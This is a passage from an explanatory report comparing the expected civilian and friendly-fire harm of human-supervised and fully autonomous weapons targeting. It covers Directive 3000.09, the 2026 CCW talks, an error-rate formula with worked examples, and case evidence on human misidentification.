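# Expected harm from human-supervised and fully autonomous targeting

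## The weapons, the forms of human control and the harms to be counted

Armed forces use machines to find targets, choose among them and steer weapons into them, but differ in how much of this work they leave to a person. An engagement is one decision to attack one target, together with the attack. Under human-supervised targeting, a person either approves each engagement or watches the weapon and can veto the engagement in time. Under fully autonomous targeting, people switch on the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without anyone deciding about each one.

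People disagree about whether human-supervised or fully autonomous targeting is safer. Machines do not tire or panic, and a good one may tell a tank from a tractor more reliably than an exhausted soldier can. But machines fail in ways that people do not, and when one copy of a program misjudges a scene, a thousand others may make the same mistake. One way to compare the two arrangements is to estimate the expected harm of each, which is the sum of all possible harms weighted by their probabilities. That requires knowing exactly what role the person has in each arrangement and which harms to count.

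### One engagement, step by step

In an invented example, a drone is circling over a road behind the front when its camera picks up a moving shape. Software classifies the shape as a vehicle, then as a truck, then as an enemy army truck. This truck, rather than the one behind it, is then selected for attack. Someone should check who else is on the road. The drone fires, the missile tracks the truck for the last few seconds, and the warhead explodes. Afterwards, an analyst reviews the footage to find out what the missile hit.

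Under the tightest form of human control, the weapon cannot fire until an operator approves the shot. Under a veto arrangement, it fires unless the operator stops it. If the operator looks away or the enemy jams the radio link, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, and an enemy truck may escape. A weapon under a veto arrangement still fires in that situation and may kill a civilian driver.

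People can also make all their decisions beforehand. Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists the usual limits: the types of target, how long the weapon operates, and the area it may cover. An officer might permit attacks on army trucks along ten kilometres of road for the next two hours. The officer has made a real decision, but about a kind of object, and the weapon applies it to particular trucks that the officer never sees. The officer has to guess in advance what will turn up, and nobody is in a position to notice if a farmer has bought an old army truck or a column of evacuees turns onto the road in the second hour.

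### Where Directive 3000.09 draws the line

The best-known official definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It covers any system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This explicitly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to fire. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

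American policy therefore counts veto weapons as autonomous. That classification is awkward for a comparison of harm, which has to estimate the value of a human check on each engagement. A veto is such a check, even if it may turn out to be a poor one. It is more useful to separate weapons whose every engagement a person can stop from those that lack this check.

Some engagements by "operator-supervised" weapons are therefore fully autonomous, but not necessarily all. The directive counts a weapon as supervised if operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon could pass that test even if its operator only had time to prevent the second shot. The operator could not have vetoed the first shot, so that engagement would be fully autonomous.

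The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which vary by weapon. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt from the review if they fire only at objects, not people. For crewed ships and bases, the exemption covers defense against attacks that come too fast, or with too many missiles at once, for slower methods to handle.

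The 2023 directive replaced one from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version drops the word "human" before "operator", but the directive's glossary still defines an operator as "a person".

Other definitions cover different sets of weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American definition the standard view and observe that it includes weapons that are decades old, including missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals and even landmines (which the directive itself excludes). For some years, Britain's defence ministry used a much narrower definition. It required an "autonomous system" to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so the ministry could truthfully declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN's Group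 of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, is closer to the American wording and covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In the United States, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on the term's meaning in July 2026. Any count of autonomous weapons, or of the people they have killed, depends heavily on the definition used.

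### Existing weapons on the scale

With the line at the check on each engagement, familiar types of weapon sort roughly like this:

| Weapon | What the person does | Under Directive 3000.09 | For comparing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that guides itself in the last stretch | Picks the target on a screen | Semi-autonomous | Human-supervised |
| Loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives and explodes) with a video link | Picks the target on a screen | Semi-autonomous | Human-supervised |
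| Loitering munition that searches for a type of target by itself | Sets area, time and target type | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Ship or missile defence on automatic, with time to stop each shot | Watches and can veto | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Human-supervised |
| The same defence against an attack too fast to follow | Switches it on | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Decision-support system | Decides on each proposed target | Not a weapon, so outside the directive | Human-supervised |

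Some weapons belong in more than one row. The American Patriot missile-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator launches the interceptor, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun use it to argue that weapons should be categorised by how they are used, not by their hardware, which seems right. A crew can change the form of control by switching modes, and an attacker can change it by sending missiles so fast that the operator has no real chance to use the veto.

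With a self-guiding drone, the operator marks a tank on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course even if the radio link drops. The operator's approval is genuine, but it applies only to what was on the screen at that moment. Some homing missiles separate the approval from the strike even further, because they lock on only after launch. These still qualify as semi-autonomous under the directive if crews rely on tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the chosen targets in its field of search. If another vehicle has driven into that field, the missile may hit it instead of the target the crew approved.

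One approval can also cover several attacks. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. If the formation has ten tanks, one human decision covers ten engagements.

Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to decide on. They are not weapons, but they have a large part in choosing targets. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists and choosing weapons, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase, while decision-support systems can also contribute to the lists beforehand, track people during the attack and estimate the damage afterwards. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system, for example, reportedly uses mobile phone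 locations to alert operators when someone already on a target list is at a given place.

The two kinds of system also differ in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The case for supervision depends entirely on that extra step, but its value varies enormously. Human-supervised targeting includes both an analyst with an hour and independent intelligence and one who clicks through a list in seconds. Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn the person into a "passive approver". Supervision is also limited because a person can reject a bad proposal but has little chance of correcting a ranking that keeps better options out of sight.

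### The harms that count

The first harm to count is civilian death and injury. Some civilians die because of a false alarm, in which the weapon or its operator mistakes a person or object that may not be attacked for a lawful target. Wounded and surrendering soldiers also count here, since the law protects them. Other civilians die because they were near a lawful target. Even purely defensive fire can kill, and Lundgren and Wood mention debris from an intercepted target falling on inhabited areas.

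The US Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement" is too narrow for counting expected harm. Its glossary definition includes collateral damage only where it goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term therefore excludes a bystander whose death was foreseen and legally acceptable, but a count of expected harm includes that bystander like any other.

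Friendly fire, like many civilian deaths, happens when a person or a machine misidentifies a target. It is counted separately here because the remedies differ. For example, transponders can identify aircraft to their own side's defences, but no equivalent exists for a family in a car.

Misses, in which a weapon or operator fails to recognise a lawful target, can also lead to harm. If a ship's defences fail to recognise an incoming missile, the crew may die, and an artillery piece that escapes attack can go on shelling a town. But misses are often harmless, as failing to attack an idle supply truck may be, so the sum includes the later losses and not the missed target itself. A comparison that left out misses would always favour a weapon that never fires. As the American directive defines it, minimising failures does not mean reducing risk to the lowest level "by never engaging targets".

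The last harm is a wider war. A mistaken shot at the wrong aircraft during a crisis might start a conflict that kills far more people than the shot, and machines on both sides may respond to each other's attacks before anyone has worked out what happened. This harm is the hardest to quantify. Its probability in any single engagement is presumably tiny, but the loss could be so large that it should not be counted as zero by leaving it out.

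The list excludes the deaths of enemy soldiers killed lawfully. This is a convention, and a pacifist would count them. The list also doesn't capture the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person, because that objection applies however accurate the machine is.

### The law, and what happened in Geneva

The law of war already applies to both human-supervised and fully autonomous targeting. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. No global treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each attack.

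States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. The expert group's earlier mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", which left open what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Turkey joined the consensus with the reservation, recorded in another UN transcript, that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

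The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted it within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

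At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. Løvold writes that by half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer contained "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

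Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". That description has some basis, since the experts must now draft an instrument rather than only elements of one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold, who plainly wanted a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it outside the convention. For now, each government decides, within the general law of war, whether a person must check every engagement.

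## Calculating expected harm from error rates

Whether it is worth having a person check every engagement depends on how often the machine errs, how often the person errs, and how much harm each kind of error does. A formula combines these factors, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration.

### The weapon on its own

Suppose a weapon examines N objects in a day, and a share r of them (the base rate) are lawful targets. The rest, such as civilians, family cars and friendly tanks, are non-targets, which the weapon should not attack.

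The weapon's classifier raises a false alarm on a share f of the non-targets and misses a share m of the lawful targets. If a share r of N objects are lawful targets, the classifier produces N(1 − r)f false alarms, Nrm misses and Nr(1 − m) correct detections.

If the weapon attacks everything it flags, each false alarm becomes a wrongful strike. Call the average harm from a wrongful strike F. M is the average harm from a missed target, with harmless misses counted as zero, and B is the average harm to bystanders in a correct strike. Adding up gives

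$$\text{expected harm} = N\,[\,(1-r)\,f\,F \;+\; r\,m\,M \;+\; r\,(1-m)\,B\,]$$

F, M and B need a common unit, such as deaths, and people will disagree about how to weigh a civilian's death against a soldier's. The formula also doesn't determine whether an attack is legal, since a commander may not knowingly attack a bus full of civilians even if doing so would lower the total expected harm.

### Adding the supervisor

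Now a supervisor reviews every object the machine flags, rejecting a share v of the false alarms and wrongly rejecting a share w of the true detections. The share w can also include lawful targets that escape while the supervisor is deciding, since the result is the same.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates what happens when operator and machine can each stop an attack. A protected object comes to harm only if both misjudge it, but a lawful target escapes if either of them takes it for protected. A second judge therefore reduces wrongful strikes and adds to the misses:

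$$\text{expected harm} = N\,[\,(1-r)\,f\,(1-v)\,F \;+\; r\,(m+(1-m)\,w)\,M \;+\; r\,(1-m)(1-w)\,B\,]$$

In this version, the supervisor cannot find targets that the machine overlooked. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, model an operator who can also attack objects that the machine passed over. Their model may suit a crew at a radar screen, but an operator who sees only the alarms cannot attack those objects.

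Subtracting the second total from the first shows when the supervisor lowers expected harm:

$$(1-r)\,f\,v\,F \;>\; r\,(1-m)\,w\,(M-B)$$

The left side is the harm avoided by stopping false alarms. The right side is the price of the lawful targets lost. It contains M − B, not just M, because a strike that the supervisor rejects also spares the bystanders. Rearranging makes the condition easier to read:

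$$\frac{M-B}{F} \;<\; \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true detections}} \times \frac{v}{w}$$

Applying the condition requires judging only how bad a missed target is compared with a wrongful strike, so nobody has to put an absolute figure on a death. The supervisor's skill enters only as the ratio of v to w. A supervisor who rejects 60% of false alarms and 60% of true detections has no skill and only makes the weapon fire less often.

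### The same weapon in two places

Suppose 50 of 1,000 objects are lawful targets and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both targets and non-targets. On average, it flags 47.5 of the 50 lawful targets and 47.5 of the 950 non-targets. If every flagged object is struck, half of the strikes are wrong, even though the classifier rarely makes a mistake about any one object, because non-targets outnumber lawful targets 19 to 1.

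A supervisor with v = 60% and w = 10% stops 28.5 false alarms and loses 4.75 lawful targets, which leaves 19 wrongful strikes and 42.75 correct ones. Ignoring harm to bystanders, this reduces expected harm unless missing a lawful target causes more than six times as much harm as a wrongful strike.

The weapon could also be left switched off, which would mean 50 missed targets and no strikes. The unsupervised weapon does less expected harm than this only if a missed target is more harmful than a wrongful strike. The supervised weapon does less expected harm than leaving it off if a missed target is more than about 0.44 times as harmful as a wrongful strike. Below that ratio, neither arrangement should be used.

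Now move the same weapon and the same supervisor to a place where 900 of the 1,000 objects are lawful targets:

| Illustrative case | 5% lawful targets | 90% lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes, unsupervised | 47.5 | 5 |
| Correct strikes, unsupervised | 47.5 | 855 |
| Wrongful strikes, supervised | 19 | 2 |
| Correct strikes, supervised | 42.75 | 769.5 |
| Supervisor lowers harm if a missed target costs less than | 6 wrongful strikes | 0.035 wrongful strikes |

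The break-even point has fallen by a factor of 171, though the machine and the supervisor are the same. At the second location, the supervisor prevents three wrongful strikes and lets 85.5 lawful targets go, or 28.5 for each wrongful strike prevented. Whether that reduces harm overall depends on the targets. If they are mostly idle supply trucks, letting 28 of them go may well do less harm than killing one family. If they are missiles on their way to a city, the supervisor does far more harm than good.

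Some places have few or no civilians. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the think tank CNAS, gives the undersea environment as an example and argues that autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully there against military vehicles. But the base rate depends on what else in the area looks like the target. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) calculates the rate of false attacks per square kilometre by multiplying the density of look-alikes by the probability that the weapon attacks one it encounters. A munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert has a far lower rate than one searching for a command van near a highway junction. In this model, a false attack also uses up the munition, so the real target may survive.

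### A base rate of one in thousands

The Patriot system faced an extreme version of this problem in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, but Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

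Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The rate per observation was lower still, because about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even so, two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board noted that the system operated largely automatically and crews were trained to trust the software, an approach that would have suited heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.

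Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the US Army later changed its procedures so that crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode. Crews still typically leave the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. This is reasonable given the base rates, since a sky full of aircraft is likely to contain many friendly ones. However, the software had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so a rule that relies on the machine's own classification could send this kind of mistake to automatic mode.

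### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The classifier in the worked example is 95% accurate in both places, but half of its strikes are wrong in one and about one in 170 are wrong in the other. At a base rate of 5%, a classifier that never flagged anything would also be 95% accurate, because it would be right about all 950 non-targets.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to assuming that false positives and false negatives are equally harmful and that the base rate will not change after testing. They surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning in general, one on its fairness and one on health. Accuracy was the most common measure at the first two, appearing in more than half of the papers.

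More refined scores can mislead too, because better detection of errors does not guarantee less harm when one kind of error is much worse than another. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon and refers doubtful days to a human reviewer. They assumed a penalty of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. A new method ranked the software's likely mistakes slightly better than the software's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is perfect), but it led to a higher penalty, 0.567 a day against 0.416, partly because it sent more days to the reviewer.

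The useful figures for a weapon are separate values of f and m, measured on the kinds of object it will meet, and an estimate of the base rate. Test-range figures may not apply in the field because, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, AI systems tend to fail in environments they were not designed for.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically gives each object a score, and the weapon fires if the score is above a threshold that someone sets. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the two error rates depend on the threshold as well as the classifier.

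If the score is a reliable probability that the object is a lawful target, the best threshold follows from the harms. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when that probability exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M-B}$$

Without the bystander term, this is the standard rule for two kinds of error that are not equally bad, as given in, for example, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026). If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should fire only when the estimated probability that the target is valid is at least 91%. If the two are equally bad, 50% is enough.

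The base rate also determines how much evidence it takes to become that sure. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, a fifth of all objects are targets and a false alarm matters two-thirds as much as a miss. A target then has to be at least 2.7 times as likely as a non-target to produce the sensor reading. If only one object in twenty were a target, the required ratio would be nearly 13.

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) calculates the trade-off between attacking the target and attacking look-alikes for a flying munition that searches for a single target. In a hypothetical search area with an average of 25 look-alikes, the threshold that gives the best chance of attacking the real target recognises it 72% of the time and, by the paper's formula, raises a false alarm on only about 2.5% of look-alikes. Even so,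 the munition has a 32% chance of attacking a look-alike, against 53.5% for the target. A stricter threshold that limits the chance of attacking a look-alike to 20% also reduces the chance of attacking the target to 48%. The stricter threshold is better unless missing the target is more than about 2.3 times as bad as attacking a look-alike.

The choice of threshold also affects how much a supervisor helps. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed that the best threshold for an automatic alarm working alone is not the best one when a person monitors the alarm. A fair comparison of supervised and autonomous targeting should therefore use the best threshold for each.

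The choice of threshold makes a large difference in the illustrative case with 5% lawful targets. If wrongful strikes and missed targets each count as one unit of harm, and bystanders are left out, expected harm at the original threshold is 50 without a supervisor and 26.25 with one. If the scores for targets and non-targets also follow two overlapping bell curves, as Douer and Meyer assume, using the best threshold for each arrangement reduces expected harm to about 16.6 without a supervisor and 16.3 with one, which removes almost all of the advantage of supervision. The unsupervised weapon's best threshold is much stricter than the original, so it recognises only 77% of lawful targets.

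But finding that threshold requires knowing the base rate in advance. The original setting was the best one for a place where half of all objects are lawful targets. If people use a weapon with that setting where only one object in twenty is a lawful target, the supervisor prevents nearly half of the harm. Supervision may therefore be most valuable as a safeguard against setting the weapon for the wrong conditions, which is roughly what happened with the Patriots. The calculation also assumes that v and w stay the same when the threshold moves, but they may not, because a supervisor who sees fewer alarms has more time for each.

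### The operator who is actually there

The comparison can favor either side, depending on what is assumed about the human supervisor. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) lets a machine decide the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to people. Its calculation counts false alarms only among the cases that the machine accepts by itself, so it assumes that the reviewers never raise one. In the notation used here, v = 100%, and if w = 0 as well, supervision could never do harm. If the supervisor approves everything, v and w are both zero, and supervision provides no benefit.

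According to Yu and colleagues, adding a reviewer who makes mistakes reduces errors only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine *on the cases under review*. In the illustrative case with 5% lawful targets, the machine is right about only half of its alarms and the supervisor is right about 75% of them, so the supervisor helps. With 90% lawful targets, the machine is right about 99.4% of its alarms and the supervisor is right about 90% of them, so the supervisor adds more errors than they remove, though the errors removed may be worse.

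In the river study, the test gave a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93%, and the measured crossing fell between 90% and 95%. At ten other river stations, the system classified every day as unlike its training data and sent them all to the reviewer. This policy had the lowest loss at eight of the ten, but only if the reviewer was perfect and had unlimited time, so handing unfamiliar situations to people makes sense only if they can cope with them.

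An operator's general skill at recognising targets also can't be used as v, because the false alarms that reach the supervisor are objects the machine has already misclassified, and some of them will look like targets to anyone. How much a person can add depends on whether they have separate information. In Douer and Meyer's model, someone half as good as the machine at telling targets from non-targets improves discrimination by at most 12% over the machine alone, even if their information is entirely independent. If both rely on the same blurry video, the gain should be smaller. The model also favours the operator by assuming that they are perfectly rational, know exactly how good the machine is and face no time pressure.

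So v and w must be measured on the people who will do the job, with the screens, workload and time they will have. If the alternative to an autonomous weapon is a soldier with no machine, that soldier's false-alarm and miss rates must be measured in the same way and used in the first formula.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average error rates, which can hide how errors cluster. Jacques expects munitions that fly the same path in the same direction to make many of the same mistakes, and suggests giving them different routes. If f is right on average, a shared fault does not change the expected number of wrongful strikes, but it may cause a hundred of them in one afternoon. The measured f also excludes any fault that nobody has yet triggered.

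The formula also leaves out deliberate efforts to change f and m. An enemy who learns what the classifier looks for can disguise real targets or make harmless objects resemble them. Escalation belongs in F in principle, but its contribution is hard to estimate. If one wrongful strike in many thousands starts a war, that strike could account for most of the average, and no test would reveal it.

Both versions of the formula use the same N, but removing the supervisor may let an army examine and attack far more objects. A machine that halves the share of strikes that are wrongful but allows three times as many strikes causes 50% more wrongful strikes.

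## How often people choose the wrong target

No army appears to publish a false-alarm rate for its soldiers. The evidence on how often people attack the wrong target comes from casualty counts, reconstructions of particular mistakes, and experiments in which soldiers or police officers decide whether to shoot. The counts show which mistakes are common and the experiments show what makes them more likely, but neither gives a value of f for the battlefield.

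### Mistaken identity and unseen bystanders

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Afghanistan's Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. The post had come under attack every day the week before, and attackers had previously used a position near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other children. The children had been cutting grass with sickles to feed their animals and carrying it in their headscarves.

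CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to this kind of mistake, which it calls misidentification. The other main cause is collateral damage to bystanders near a real target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), which draws on about 2,000 incidents from several wars, reports that commanders in Afghanistan at first assumed nearly all the harm was collateral. Their countermeasures between 2006 and 2008 failed partly because of this assumption, since more precise bombs do not protect civilians who are targeted by mistake.

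Bystanders usually died because nobody knew they were there. Families were hiding in buildings that looked empty, or someone walked into the area after the military had estimated the risk. Drone operators often zoomed in on the target just before firing, which made it harder to notice anyone approaching, so some crews learned to switch to a wider view first.

The share of incidents attributed to misidentification varies greatly between counts. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, examined the US military's own assessments of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018, which Khan had obtained through a lawsuit. The New York Times found misidentification in only 4% of the cases where the military accepted that civilians had probably been harmed. At the sites its reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly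 a third of the deaths and injuries. The reporters could interview survivors and check death certificates, while military investigators relied heavily on video and strike logs. In one case, reviewers concluded that an "unknown heavy object" someone had dragged into a building was a person the size of a child.

Even 17% is far below CNA's figure of half, but CNA measured a share of casualties and included shootings by ground troops, whereas the Times counted incidents and looked only at airstrikes. CNA's figure also has little independent confirmation. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper from the Pentagon's Joint Staff, also calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but Larry Lewis of CNA wrote it. It says reliable counts exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war.

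### Why a count of mistakes is not an error rate

Calculating a false-alarm rate requires knowing how many non-targets people correctly left alone, which armies rarely count. In the first half of 2005, US forces at checkpoints or in convoys in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties by firing on people who seemed threatening, but nobody knows how many harmless cars they let pass.

When harmless cars vastly outnumber dangerous ones, soldiers can fire on many harmless cars even if f is very low. As an invented example, suppose soldiers at checkpoints see 100,000 cars, five of which carry bombs, and fire on one harmless car in 1,000. They will fire on about 100 harmless cars and at most five dangerous ones. A machine would need an even lower f to do better.

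Friendly-fire figures have a similar problem, because they usually give a share of an army's own losses. CNA attributes 19 of 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17%, to friendly fire. At Nasiriyah, an A-10 attack aircraft killed at least ten Marines after its pilots had heard that no friendly troops were north of a bridge. One mistake can account for more than half of such a total. For the 1991 Gulf War, the usual estimate is about a quarter of American combat deaths. That share was high partly because the Iraqi army killed few Americans, so we can infer little from it about how often American crews misjudged what they saw.

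### What reduced the mistakes in Afghanistan

Human error rates also change. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan systematically tracked civilian casualties and looked for patterns in them. Commanders restricted airstrikes on homes, then extended the same caution to outdoor gatherings when analysts noticed that crews were still attacking those. They also told troops who had called in airstrikes in self-defence to end them once the danger had passed. Before an operation, units studied normal village life and posted snipers so that they would need fewer bombs.

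Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling, and that harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. According to UN figures cited in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Afghanistan's Lesson*, US and NATO forces caused 39% of civilian deaths in 2008 and 9% in 2012, although that share would also fall if insurgents killed more people. The Joint Staff paper found that reducing civilian harm did not appear to hurt the mission or the troops. If so, soldiers reduced false alarms without missing many more real targets, though insurgents who got away are hard to count.

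Some precautions failed. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but this caused more civilian harm than it prevented, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers. Some soldiers used green lasers to tell drivers to stop, but drivers took green to mean go.

### Fatigue, fear, expectation and anger

Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, tested 20 American infantrymen with live ammunition. Silhouettes popped up for 0.6 seconds, and the position of a white line on each one showed whether to shoot it. The soldiers made decision errors 32% of the time after watching a 49-minute film about trains, and 48% of the time after a tiring computer task of the same length. Fatigue worsened their decisions about whether to fire, but not their aim. The tired soldiers who shot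 fastest tended to fire wrongly most often.

Those rates are far too high to apply to combat. The exposures were very short, and participants were supposed to shoot at four out of five silhouettes, which encourages a habit of firing. A sentry who sees mostly civilians may form a habit of holding fire. The increase with fatigue is more informative than either rate.

The evidence on lost sleep is mixed. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review of 32 studies, 25 of which linked sleep loss to riskier decisions, though some tests used tasks such as inflating a virtual balloon for a reward. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% of whom were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.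 He gives no figure for rested cadets, so it is unclear how much of this was due to tiredness rather than obedience.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress*, 48 American servicemen spent two days on half their normal sleep and food, and their tactical decision scores fell by only 1.7%. In earlier live-fire tests described in *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning*, sleep loss made conventional troops less accurate, but not special forces.

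Fear and time pressure seem to cause more errors. In one experiment that Heller describes, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were armed or surrendering. Anxiety almost doubled their error rate, to nearly 20%. *A Reasonable Officer* reports on a realistic police scenario in which 34 of 122 participants made at least one lethal mistake. About one in five shot a bystander who suddenly pulled out a phone and pointed it at the participant while saying that they were filming. Fourteen participants shot a person holding a knife but threatening only self-harm, and the odds of this mistake rose by 12% with each year of police service.

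People's expectations also affect their judgments. Heller cites experiments in which participants shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men, although they could tell guns from phones equally well in both cases. They needed less certainty before shooting a black man, which in a classifier would be a lower threshold. In another study, people who were holding a gun were more likely to mistake a harmless object in someone else's hand for one. And when Patriot operators judged simulated aircraft, they made more mistakes if the misleading signs came first.

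Anger is harder to study in a laboratory. In a 2006 US Army survey of American troops in Iraq, about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Heller cites a study that found such abuse more common among angry soldiers. Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines in the Army's survey agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. These findings don't show how often anger leads a soldier to kill the wrong person.

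### The Vincennes, Kabul and a ridge in Khowst

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. A crew member reported an identification signal associated with F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground, since the airliner was transmitting a civilian code, which the ship's Aegis combat system received. The crew radioed warnings but got no reply. As the plane approached, crew members called out that it was descending towards the ship, while Aegis recorded a steady climb. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

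Navy investigators compared the crew's reports with the ship's recordings. They concluded that stress had probably played a major part and that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. An analysis that Heller cites attributes the error to the captain's early guess that the plane was hostile, which he held on to even though crew members suggested more than once that it might be civilian.

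The case is strong evidence for trusting instruments over frightened people, but weaker evidence for letting a ship fire by itself. Aegis correctly reported the airliner's altitude and transponder code. Whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner depends on its rule for an aircraft that did not answer and was flying towards the ship from a military airfield. In 2003, the Patriot system's software misclassified friendly aircraft.

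On 29 August 2021, US forces had hours to identify a target in Kabul, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had minutes. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021) reports that a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members three days earlier. Intelligence pointed to another attack using a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. A drone crew followed one that belonged to an Afghan aid worker.

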